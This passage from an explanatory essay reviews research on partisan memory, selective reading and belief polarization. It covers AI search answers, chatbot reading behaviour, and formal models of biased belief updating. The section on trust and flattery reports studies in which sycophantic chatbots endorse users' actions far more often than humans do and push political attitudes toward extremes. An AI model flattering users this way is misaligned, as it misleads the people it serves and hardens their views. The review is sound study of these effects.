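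Both research teams explain such errors through source monitoring. Memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from how vivid and familiar a memory feels and whether it fits what else they know. A scandal about the other side fits easily, so it feels familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign that they heard about it at the time. The memory is a reconstruction, partly supplied by the person's beliefs.

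If people's beliefs fill gaps in this way, memory for real events should be less partisan because it has fewer gaps. The evidence from two studies is mixed. PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates that partisan biases can promote false memories* describes experiments by Miles Armaly and Adam Enders, with 819 and 962 participants, which found partisan bias in memories of invented events but not of real ones. But in a study of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, reported in PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans misremember events surrounding the capital riot*, members of each party recalled more stories that favoured their side, whether true or false. Partisan memory could explain this pattern for the true stories, but Democrats and Republicans may also have followed different news coverage.

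### Numbers that change direction

People can also distort accurate information they have just read. Jason Coronel, Shannon Poulsen and Matthew Sweitzer gave 110 people a short text with figures on each of four public issues, then unexpectedly asked them to write the figures down. Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019) explains that two of the texts matched what most people expected and two did not. According to one of the surprising texts, the number of Mexican immigrants in the United States fell from 12.8 million in 2007 to 11.7 million in 2014.

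People usually remembered the direction of a change correctly when it matched common expectations, but often reversed it when it didn't. Some remembered 12.8 and 11.7 million exactly but swapped them, turning the fall into a rise. In a second study, people passed the figures along a chain from memory. The first person in each chain reported a rise of 900,000 on average, and by the end of the chain the average had grown to 4.6 million.

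Eye-tracking showed that participants looked back and forth between the surprising figures, which complicates the idea that attention protects memory. They noticed that something was odd, but unlike Eagly's participants, they may not have had an argument to make about it. Someone who only feels surprised has two numbers and an expectation, without having worked out a reason for the fall in immigration that would help her remember its direction. Coronel mentions that explaining the figures might have reduced the errors.

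The experiment isn't strictly about selective retention, because the researchers tested which figures people in general would expect and didn't measure each participant's own beliefs. Expecting something is also different from wanting it, since someone who welcomes immigration may assume it is rising just as readily as someone who opposes it. The research group's announcement, COPS's *Coronel, Poulsen and Sweitzer have forthcoming paper in Human Communication Research* (2019), accordingly attributes the errors to schemas, the general ideas people use to organise information.

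### Forgetting bad news about oneself

Economists have looked for motivated forgetting, in which people forget information because they would rather not have it. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people positive or negative feedback and measured their beliefs at different times. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, but the effect of negative feedback faded. People also recalled the two kinds of feedback unequally. The bias was smaller when Zimmermann rewarded people for accurate beliefs, which suggests that they still had at least partial access to the information.

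People also remember selectively outside the laboratory. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned each time how they had done compared with the others. The managers remembered their past performance as better than it was, and those with rosier memories also tended to be more overconfident about the future. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024), a theoretical paper on selective memory, cites a study in which investors were more likely to remember the good returns of shares they had bought.

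People can remember selectively without pushing bad news out of their minds. Wolsink and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately trying not to think of certain words had no significant effect on forgetting when they analyzed neutral and negative words separately. Thinking about words did make people recall them faster. These results fit less well with suppression than with the argument by Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, that what people rehearse biases what they later recall and believe. Someone who enjoys thinking about a compliment will strengthen her memory of it without trying to forget a criticism.

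It is less clear whether any of this applies to politics. A poor result threatens a person's self-image, whereas an article about the minimum wage usually doesn't. A ranking may also be harder to argue with than an economist, so people have less opportunity for the active defence that would make them remember the ranking.

People's memory of their own political views may be closer to these cases. PsyPost's *Voters rewrite past election predictions to protect their political identities* describes a study that questioned people in three countries before and after elections, and asked Americans to recall what they had predicted. Such errors matter for research on polarization because Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how far their opinions had moved, and a student who misremembers her earlier opinion will also misjudge how much it has changed.

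### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate people's memory of what they read from false memories of things they never read. In careful experiments, people remember opposing arguments about as well as ones they agree with, but they can still falsely remember an invented scandal about the other side because it sounds right. For example, Marta could pass a test on all the articles she read and later falsely remember reading one that doesn't exist.

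Delay might explain some of the rest. Slate's invented events were set between one and eleven years before the survey, and Zimmermann's negative feedback lost its effect only with time. Memory of opposing arguments may also fade faster over months. But a two-week delay made no difference in Eagly's experiments, and the Irish poster story was supposedly recent, so partisan errors can occur without long delays.

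Selective attention is a more likely reason than selective retention for people to remember less of the other side after everyday searching. Eagly and colleagues gave participants the opposing message, and Greenwald and Sakumura made theirs rate every statement. In everyday searching, people can leave after a paragraph, so they will often remember less of the opposing case because they read less of it, even if their memory is unbiased. Researchers couldn't distinguish this from selective retention with a memory test given a week later.

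People may also remember a conclusion but forget the reasons for it. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023) studied this in 612 people in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. After a correction, people usually update their beliefs very well at first, but then drift back towards what they believed before. Forgetting the correction predicts this drift. If Joel read a good study that softened his view of the minimum wage, he might return to his old opinion once he forgot the study.

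On its own, this would only bring him back to where he began. For his view to become more extreme, he would have to forget the reasons against it faster than those that support it. Suppose he starts his search at −2. The articles on his side move him one point further against a rise, and the opposing articles move him one point back, so he finishes at −2. If a month later he has kept the whole effect of the first group but only half of the second, he will be at −2.5. He would have become slightly more extreme after reading balanced evidence and judging it fairly, but a questionnaire at the end of the search would have shown no change. Guess and Coppock found effects of evidence after ten days or more, but ten days may be too short to rule this out.

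*Polarization and Belief Entrenchment Through Memory* (Kuang, Tang and Weber, 2026) describes a planned experiment that tests part of this idea. About 4,200 people will see 20 headlines from opinion articles on an American policy, balanced between the two sides. Some participants will then write about the headlines that best fit their own view, some about those that fit it least, and others about an unrelated topic. About 24 hours later, all of them will report what they remember and how far they support the policy. In a companion experiment, just before they answer, some people will see a visual cue linked to the earlier headlines. If those who rehearsed their own side come to support it more than the others do, memory alone can polarize people who have seen the same balanced information. The effect could be weaker for full articles, which give people more to argue against than headlines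 do.

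## Reading one AI-written answer instead of a list of results

If Marta had asked a chatbot, she would have got a few paragraphs about the minimum wage instead of ten links. She couldn't have opened three articles that agreed with her and one that didn't, because the language model would already have combined material from both sides. She might have read the opposing economist's view in the middle of a paragraph she had already started.

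A merged answer should make some kinds of selectivity harder, because an opposing argument no longer has its own headline or newspaper name, the kinds of cue that seemed to prompt selective attention in lists and feeds. But Marta can still skim a sentence, disbelieve it or forget it, and she can steer the next answer with her next question. How much of each side she sees now depends largely on what the model includes in its few hundred words. If the answer favors one side and she didn't ask for that, the result is de facto selectivity.

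### Few people go past the answer

Many AI-written answers link to their sources, so readers could still treat them as a list of results, but few do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including about 91,000 visits to Google results pages. About 18 per cent of the searches produced an AI Overview, a summary by Google's model that appears above the ordinary results.

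| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The study was observational, and overviews appear more often for some kinds of query than for others. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But someone looking for a quick fact can type similar words to someone who wants to read widely on a subject. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some people who searched in March may have seen a slightly different page.

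According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, people in a usability study clicked more of the links inside overviews (7.4 per cent on desktop computers and 19 per cent on phones), but most still relied on the summary.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026 and got an AI overview for 13.7 per cent of them. The figure was 64.7 per cent for queries phrased as questions and markedly lower for politically sensitive topics. Nearly 30 per cent of the websites that the overviews cited were not on the first page of results, so an overview isn't just a summary of the list beneath it.

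### Which parts of an answer people look at

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded the gaze of 36 people in Melbourne as they used imitation Google pages with an AI overview above ten ordinary results. On average, participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten results together for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is 170 milliseconds per word of the overview and 34 per word of the results. Most adults need about 250 milliseconds per word to read a text in full, so participants probably skipped parts of the overview too.

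The overview's position at the top may not be the only reason it attracted attention. In an earlier study, people looked more at the first ordinary result than at the adverts above it. Allawati and colleagues suspect that their participants looked at the overviews out of interest.

Readers also pay more attention to some parts of an answer than to others. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots about subjects they chose. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, especially when the answer was long. Some read steadily to the end, others kept going back, and a few barely read at all. People who barely read may be more common in everyday life than in the study, because the researchers removed some workers partly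 for looking at too little of the text. An industry study of 70 people, described in PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025), also found that most people read only the beginning.

The effect of an answer's order can therefore look like selective attention. If Marta asks about the benefits of a higher minimum wage and the last paragraph covers job losses, she may miss it just as an unbiased reader would. Researchers could distinguish the two by moving that paragraph to the top, because someone avoiding opposing arguments would still tend to skip it.

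Neither eye-tracking study compared text that supported readers' views with text that opposed them. Allawati and colleagues left out politics and health to avoid discomfort, and they removed the source links from the overviews for technical reasons. Chang and colleagues wanted to predict which answers people preferred. When participants compared two answers, a program using only the text picked the preferred one about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adding gaze and mouse movements raised this to 64 per cent, so how people read an answer is only a rough guide to whether they like it.

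### Clicks and reading times in the chatbot experiment

Sharma and colleagues found that chatbot users asked more slanted questions than web searchers. They also recorded some of what people did with the results. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Average | Congenial | Opposing | Congenial share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles clicked (web search) | 4.48 (4.27) | 3.28 (3.11) | 58% |
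| Seconds spent reading answers (chat) | 116.6 (177.62) | 78.66 (111.90) | 60% |
| Thumbs-up given to answers (chat) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Thumbs-down given to answers (chat) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 67% |

Both groups leaned towards their own side by about the same amount, but these figures are only suggestive. The standard deviations of the reading times are larger than the averages, which means a few people had very long times, perhaps because they had left the screen.

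Sharma and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences, and the averages alone don't settle the matter. Each person could contribute to both columns, so the result depends on how closely a person's two figures go together. For the 40 web searchers, if the number of congenial articles someone clicked had no relation to the number of opposing ones, the test statistic would be

t = (4.48 − 3.28) / (√(4.27² + 3.11²) / √40) ≈ 1.4

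A difference usually counts as statistically significant when t is about 2 or more. If the two numbers had a correlation of 0.5, because some people click a lot on everything, t would be about 2.0. For the 75 chat users' reading times, the same two assumptions give t values of 1.6 and 2.1. Either difference could be real or due to chance.

Even if there is a real difference in reading time, it could come from the questions users asked rather than from selective attention. Chat users asked more congenial questions than opposing ones, probably about four to one in the group without source links. If a supporter of sanctuary cities asks about their benefits, she will mostly get text about benefits, so she will spend longer on congenial text even if she gives every sentence equal attention.

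The thumbs-down ratings fit this explanation. Participants gave congenial answers more thumbs-up but also more thumbs-down, which makes sense if they received more of those answers but would be odd if they just liked them better. The numbers are tiny, though. If the averages are per person, participants gave about six thumbs-down in total to congenial answers and three to opposing ones.

The web searchers' clicks are harder to explain this way, because their queries barely favored either side and the collection held similar numbers of documents for each. Their choices from the list are therefore better evidence of selectivity. Researchers would need to compare the time people spend per word on sentences that support and oppose their views within the same text to find selective attention in a merged answer.

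### Answers that mention the other side

An AI-written answer can acknowledge both sides and still favor one. Leung and Urminsky showed each of 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries about caffeine, petrol prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The answers acknowledged the opposing view. For example, the one on caffeine's health benefits included a warning that too much can cause insomnia, restlessness and muscle tremors.

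People's beliefs still differed in the direction of the query. The effect was d = 0.53 for both petrol prices and crime rates, and 0.50 for nuclear energy. The difference was also significant for caffeine (p < 0.001), which implies an effect of at least about 0.5, given roughly 190 people per topic.

ChatGPT's answers affected beliefs about petrol prices about as much as Google results for the same queries did. They had more effect on beliefs about crime and much less on beliefs about nuclear energy, perhaps because the nuclear energy answers included some of the opposing view. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different people at different times.

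Even a fair-minded reader would think better of caffeine after reading an answer mostly about its benefits, so the result doesn't mean that participants ignored the sentences about the other side. Leung and Urminsky assigned the material at random, as in the Google experiments, so the result shows only that readers follow the overall slant of a text, whichever side it favors.

In a later experiment, the researchers varied the balance of the answers while 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros, cons and several perspectives, also in about 250 words. People who got the broader answers had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 against 3.40, d ≈ 0.39). Both groups rated their answers equally useful and relevant.

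Readers must therefore have taken in some material they hadn't asked for. Leung and Urminsky conclude that, on subjects like these, broader answers still help even though people tend to discount unwelcome evidence. They expect the benefit to be smaller on politically polarized subjects, where people are more motivated to resist such evidence.

Some systems broaden the query before they search. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an AI-assisted version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing didn't do this consistently, and slanted queries about caffeine still led its users to slanted beliefs.

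### What people learn from a summary

A ready-made answer removes much of the effort of comparing sources. Melumad and Yun, in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), argue that this leaves people with shallower knowledge. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Their theory predicts a difference between people who use a language model and people who search the web, even when both get the same core facts.

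Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that participants used Google or ChatGPT and then wrote advice for a friend. The researchers judged the depth of participants' knowledge from self-reports, human ratings and automated text analysis. Knowledge from the chatbot was shallower, even in tests where both groups received identical facts. Another 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these raters found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

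These experiments are about learning in general, and the advice people wrote straight after searching doesn't show what they would remember a week later. But the experiments suggest one way merged answers might affect selective retention. Eagly and colleagues think people remember opposing arguments because they argue back. If people read summaries more passively, they may argue back less and remember less of the other side. To find out, researchers would need to present the same disputed arguments as a single answer and as a list of results, then test people's memory later.

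### Trust and flattery

A merged answer also changes what people can distrust. Joel might dismiss a study because he read about it in a newspaper he dislikes. If he doesn't know where the claim came from, he can't dismiss it for that reason, but he can still decide that the chatbot is biased.

Allawati and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the ordinary search results or the AI overview more. Of the 33 who answered, 15 trusted the results more, 12 trusted the overview more, and the rest were neutral or mixed. Some who distrusted the overview said they couldn't tell where its information came from, but the researchers had removed its links, which probably made this harder. Those who trusted the overview mostly mentioned convenience, which is a weak reason to believe an answer.

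Chatbots can also win people over by agreeing with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" A chatbot will probably agree, and it will probably also agree if asked whether they are getting shorter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In their experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Those conflicts were personal, so the results may not apply to opinions about policy.

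Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied political opinions directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, they found that flattering chatbots made attitudes more extreme. They also warn of people's "preference for and blindness to" such chatbots, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Sharma and colleagues' participants showed a similar blindness.

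The finding is about attitude polarization, but it may not involve selective attention, perception or retention, because a chatbot that sides with Marta will probably give her mostly arguments for a higher minimum wage.

A chatbot that disagrees with people doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect, partly because they may not notice the disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly reported whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. But participants found its stance less clear when it disagreed, particularly when it was on their own political side. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious.

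Other people may notice and hold their views more firmly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to persuade 336 people. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations and needs a proper test, especially since several earlier reports of backlash did not hold up.

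### Talking to a model without growing further apart

*DeliberationBench* found no clear sign that conversations with chatbots drive political groups apart. We would expect the groups to move apart if merged answers strongly encouraged people to accept their own side and ignore the other. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals with a model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to a model about travel.

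People who had discussed policy changed their answers on American political issues by an average of 0.94 points in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that is noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, however, barely changed. Judging from the reported p-value, the true change in the gap was probably between about −0.13 and +0.19, so a slight widening is possible but a large one is unlikely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, though they had planned to examine how widely opinions were spread.

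The results on that measure are slightly more concerning. After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's opinions was 0.11 higher on American politics and 0.10 higher on AI policy, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the earlier deliberative polls. But the increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may not have caused it.

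The chatbots may explain why this result differs from Rathje and colleagues'. *DeliberationBench* didn't try to make its models flatter people, and opinions shifted in directions broadly similar to those in the deliberative polls. A flattering chatbot would tell Democrats and Republicans different things, which could push them apart.

The stable gap also doesn't show that people read the answers evenly. Democrats and Republicans could each have skimmed the arguments they disliked and still moved by similar amounts in the same direction.

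## How small biases at several steps can add up to polarization

The biases in the earlier experiments can matter even if each is small, because small losses at several steps can add up. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this happens, and several mathematical models show what happens as people keep receiving evidence.

### Counting evidence with odds

Suppose Marta thinks there is a two-thirds probability (odds of 2:1) that a large rise in the minimum wage would help low-paid workers overall. Joel thinks the probability is one third (odds of 1:2).

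The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If Marta is three times as likely to come across a certain study when the rise helps as when it doesn't, the ratio is 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she multiplies her odds by this ratio. One such study takes her from 2:1 to 6:1, and an equally strong study on the other side takes her back to 2:1.

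Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 3 (ln 3) is about 1.10, so each study for the claim adds 1.10 to the logarithm of Marta's odds (her *log odds*), and each study against it subtracts 1.10.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A search brings up ten independent items, each favouring one side by 3 to 1. The share of items that are congenial is s. The chance that the person takes in a congenial item and keeps it is a, and the chance that she does so with an opposing item is b. On average, her log odds change in favour of her own view by

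10 × ln 3 × [s·a − (1 − s)·b]

| | s | a | b | Congenial items kept | Opposing items kept | Marta's odds | Joel's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced results, biased uptake | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 2:1 to 6:1 | 1:2 to 1:6 |
| Biased results, even uptake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2:1 to 6:1 | 1:2 to 1:6 |
| Biased results, closer study of the other side | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no change | no change |

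When the results are balanced but uptake is biased, Marta and Joel see the same page. Each keeps three of the five items that support their view and two of the five that oppose it, and the one extra item triples the odds they give to their own view. Marta goes from 67 to 86 per cent sure that the rise would help, and Joel goes from 33 to 14 per cent. The gap between them more than doubles, from 33 percentage points to 71.

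When only the results are biased, each reader sees six congenial items and four opposing ones, perhaps because of how they worded their queries. They read and remember the items without favouring either side. They end up with exactly the same opinions as in the previous case, so we can't tell from their opinions where the bias came in. If they also study the opposing items more closely, as people do when they look for flaws in them, the two biases cancel out.

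Biases in the same direction reinforce each other. If Marta sees the biased page and also has the biased uptake (s = 0.6, a = 0.6, b = 0.4), her odds rise ninefold, to 18:1.

The chances a and b each combine several steps. Suppose Marta has a 90 per cent chance of reading a congenial item, the same chance of accepting it once read, and the same chance of remembering it once accepted. For opposing items, each chance is 80 per cent. She then keeps about 73 per cent of the congenial items (0.9³) and 51 per cent of the opposing ones (0.8³). On a balanced page, this would multiply her odds by 3.3. If she were biased only in choosing what to read, and accepted and remembered all of it, her odds would be multiplied by 1.7.

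This assumes that people don't correct for what they missed. In the first row of the table, Marta loses five of the ten items, and a lost item was more likely to be opposing than congenial. Suppose three quarters of all items would be congenial if her view were right, and one quarter if it were wrong. She should expect to lose 45 per cent of items if she is right and 55 per cent if she is wrong, so each lost item is weak evidence against her, with a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.55. Five lost items multiply her odds by about 0.37, which nearly cancels the tripling and leaves her at 2.2:1. Few people would do this calculation, but Marta could approximate it by reminding herself that she had skipped most of the opposing items.

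The items also have to be independent. Ten articles about the same study should count as one piece of evidence, and a reader who treats them as ten will become far too confident, whichever side they favor. The real gap between a and b may also be smaller than in the illustration. In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, supporters of an increase moved at least as far after opposing videos as after congenial ones, which suggests that people can take in both arguments about equally when they see them in full.

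### When a wrong belief lasts for ever

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) works out when selective reading can keep Joel from ever accepting that the minimum wage helps low-paid workers, even if it does and most good evidence eventually shows it.

In their model, a person weighs two hypotheses, starting at even odds, and receives a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ (theta), which is more than one half. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads each signal against it as support with probability q, but she always reads signals that support it correctly. She doesn't know that she misreads anything, and she otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

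Suppose Joel leans towards the wrong hypothesis. A signal can seem to support him in two ways. It may really point the wrong way, which has probability 1 − θ. Or it may point to the truth and he misreads it, which has probability qθ. His mistaken belief tends to grow stronger when these add up to more than one half:

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2

qθ > θ − 1/2

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If three quarters of signals point to the truth, the threshold is one third. When q is at or below it, Joel's wrong belief eventually returns to even odds. He may then go wrong again, but in the end he settles on the truth, because a correct belief always tends to grow stronger.

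When q is above the threshold, a wrong belief can last for ever, but doesn't always. With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.5, signals seem to support Joel's mistake 62.5 per cent of the time. Once he has counted one more signal for the wrong hypothesis than for the right one, a standard result about random walks puts his chance of ever returning to even odds at 0.375/0.625, or 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that he never does. The first signal misleads one person in four. Including those who return to even odds and start again, about 13 per cent of people end up certain of the wrong hypothesis after unlimited evidence.

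| Chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis | θ = 0.60 | θ = 0.67 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.25 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| q = 0.33 | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| q = 0.50 | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| q = 0.75 | 38% | 31% | 22% |

The danger is greatest when each piece of evidence is weak and people start out with an opinion. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, someone who begins 60 per cent sure of a false claim has a 72 per cent chance of never giving it up. If the evidence is weak enough, almost any tendency to misread it can create this danger, although Rabin and Schrag doubt that people pay attention to evidence that weak.

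Rabin and Schrag add that the results would be similar if people overlooked opposing evidence instead of misreading it. But people would have to overlook evidence more often than they would have to misread it, because a misread signal also adds support to the wrong side. If Joel only overlooks evidence, his mistake grows only if misleading signals outnumber the opposing ones he notices, or 1 − θ > θ(1 − q). This gives q > 2 − 1/θ, twice the earlier threshold. With θ = 0.75, he would have to overlook more than two thirds of the evidence against him.

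The bias in the ten-item illustration is much weaker than that, since Joel is only a third less likely to keep an opposing item than a supporting one. That is enough to polarize him on a balanced page, but it wouldn't protect a false belief forever if three quarters of what he found went against it. Dismissing an opposing study as badly done is also closer to overlooking it than to misreading it, because the reader gives it no weight. A permanent mistake therefore seems to need either very heavy filtering or a habit of misreading opposing evidence as support.

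Rabin and Schrag's model also predicts that people will on average be too confident. Someone who has recently changed sides is an exception. Before she switched, she was misreading evidence for her new view, so she has probably seen more of it than she realises.

As support for the model, Rabin and Schrag cite a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, who led students to believe that a nine-year-old girl came from either a poor or a well-off neighbourhood. Students who knew only her background put her reading at grade 3.90 on average if they thought the neighbourhood was poor and 4.29 if they thought it was well-off. Others also watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success. Their averages were 3.71 and 4.67, so the gap more than doubled even though both groups saw the same video. The researchers created the two expectations themselves, so the result can't be due to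 other differences between the groups, as it might be with supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

### Storing an interpretation instead of the evidence

Rabin and Schrag don't explain why people misread evidence. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) suggests that people have to interpret ambiguous evidence as soon as they see it, and later remember only their interpretation.

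In Fryer and colleagues' model, some signals clearly favour one hypothesis and others are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so a person with perfect memory would ignore them when forming a long-run opinion. But the people in the model interpret each ambiguous signal to fit their current beliefs, remember it as ordinary evidence and forget that it was ambiguous.

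The paper works through an example in which each clear signal doubles or halves the odds. Two people start at 3:1 and 1:3 on the same claim, and both see three clear signals for it, two against it and five ambiguous ones, in the same order. If they ignored the ambiguous signals, both would double their odds, to 6:1 and 2:3, and be closer to agreement. But the believer counts all five ambiguous signals as support and finishes at 192:1, while the sceptic counts them all as opposition and finishes at 1:48.

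Such a split can become permanent if the share of ambiguous signals exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a clear signal is correct. This is the same threshold as Rabin and Schrag's, with ambiguity in place of misreading. In the example, p is two thirds, so the threshold is one quarter, and the share of ambiguous signals is above it at one half.

The order of the evidence matters too. Someone who leans slightly towards a claim but first sees two clear signals against it will interpret all later ambiguous signals as evidence against it. The same signals in another order could have convinced her of the claim. Similarly, a person with only a faint opinion about the minimum wage could end up on either side, depending on which articles she read first.

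Fryer and colleagues argue that interpreting ambiguous evidence according to one's existing beliefs is close to the best policy for someone who has to act immediately and cares little about the distant future. A more patient person would do better to classify such evidence at random for a while, and rely on her beliefs only after she has learned more.

To test the model, Fryer and colleagues asked 608 people online about the death penalty and climate change. On each topic, participants read six summaries of real research. Earlier readers had judged two of the summaries to be on one side, two on the other and two in the middle. Participants' existing beliefs affected what they thought the summaries showed. Interpretations differed by 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite extremes of belief.

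The evidence that this made them more extreme is weaker. The spread of opinion grew significantly on climate change (p = 0.03) but not on the death penalty (p = 0.45). Over half of the participants moved further from the average final opinion on at least one topic, which the paper counts as polarizing. For either topic alone, the figure was 33 per cent. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the change may be noise.

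In Fryer and colleagues' experiment, people skewed their reading of evidence on their own side towards their beliefs, but their beliefs had much less effect on how they read opposing evidence. Rabin and Schrag's model assumes the reverse, though Fryer and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to settle this. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found better support for the general idea in an experiment on financial advice. Almost two thirds of their participants made choices consistent with a limited-memory model, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they currently believe.

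### Forgetting to make room

People can also polarize without misreading anything. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, simulated groups of 50 people discussing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty. There were 500 reasons of varying strength, some on each side. Each person could remember seven of them and believed whatever those seven supported on balance. At every step, one randomly chosen person shared a reason, and everyone heard and understood it correctly.

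The outcome depended on what people forgot when an eighth reason arrived. If they forgot one at random, the group came to hold the same reasons after about 3,600 steps on average. If they forgot the weakest, it took about 800. But if they worked out which side the eight reasons favoured overall, and then forgot the weakest reason *against* that side, only 36 of 1,000 groups came to hold the same reasons. The rest nearly always split into two camps, each with its own reasons and increasingly sure of itself.

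This got worse when everyone also received a random reason from the outside world at each step, and none of the 1,000 groups agreed. Many groups still split when people had larger memories. When everyone could remember half of the 100 reasons in the world, 68 per cent of groups split through discussion alone and about 82 per cent split when they also received outside information.

Singer and colleagues argue that this way of forgetting is rational. They imagine Ada, who can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a claim, and 6 and 8 against it, so she leans slightly against. Then she hears a new reason of strength 5 in favour. All five reasons support the claim by 18 to 14. If she now forgets the weakest reason, which is the new one, she rejects the claim again, although she has just seen that the full evidence supports it. If she forgets the weakest opposing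 reason instead, she continues to accept the claim.

But it has a drawback. Once Ada forgets the opposing reason of strength 6, her remaining reasons favour the claim by 18 to 8. Her conclusion is still right, but the margin has grown from 4 to 10 without any new evidence. She could avoid both mistakes by remembering the balance itself, "slightly in favour", even after forgetting some of the reasons. The model rules this out, because people in it believe only what their current reasons support.

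A reviewer of the paper raised a related problem, that the rule can make someone discard a strong opposing reason to keep a trivial congenial one. Singer and colleagues tried two milder versions. In one, people protected their own side only when they already had a strong opinion. In the other, they counted congenial reasons as twice as important when choosing what to forget. Between 49 and 88 per cent of groups still split. The result is fairly robust if people forget in this way, but in Eagly's experiments people usually remembered opposing arguments about as well as congenial ones.

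### Can it be rational to polarize?

Whether such divergence is irrational depends partly on whether people count the same belief twice. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. She can reasonably give a good student the benefit of the doubt, but if she then treats the high mark as fresh proof that the student is good, she is using her original opinion to support itself. Lord and colleagues, who criticised their participants for the same mistake, thought it reasonable to be more sceptical of a surprising study, but not to become surer of one's opinion because of that scepticism.

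In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that people can polarize without this mistake. He begins with a clearly unreasonable dogmatist, who reasons that since her view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores it. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, she would believe whichever she heard first. Kelly accepts the common principle that the order in which people receive evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. By that standard, the people in Fryer and colleagues' model aren't fully rational either.

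Participants in polarization experiments examined opposing evidence more closely rather than ignoring it. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence takes this as confirmation and thinks no more about it. A sceptic looks for another explanation and finds that the neighbouring state is much poorer. Now that she knows of a plausible alternative, she should give the murder figures less weight. Her prior opinion made her look, but what she found justifies her conclusion. Kelly argues more generally that how far evidence supports a claim depends on which other explanations a person is aware of.

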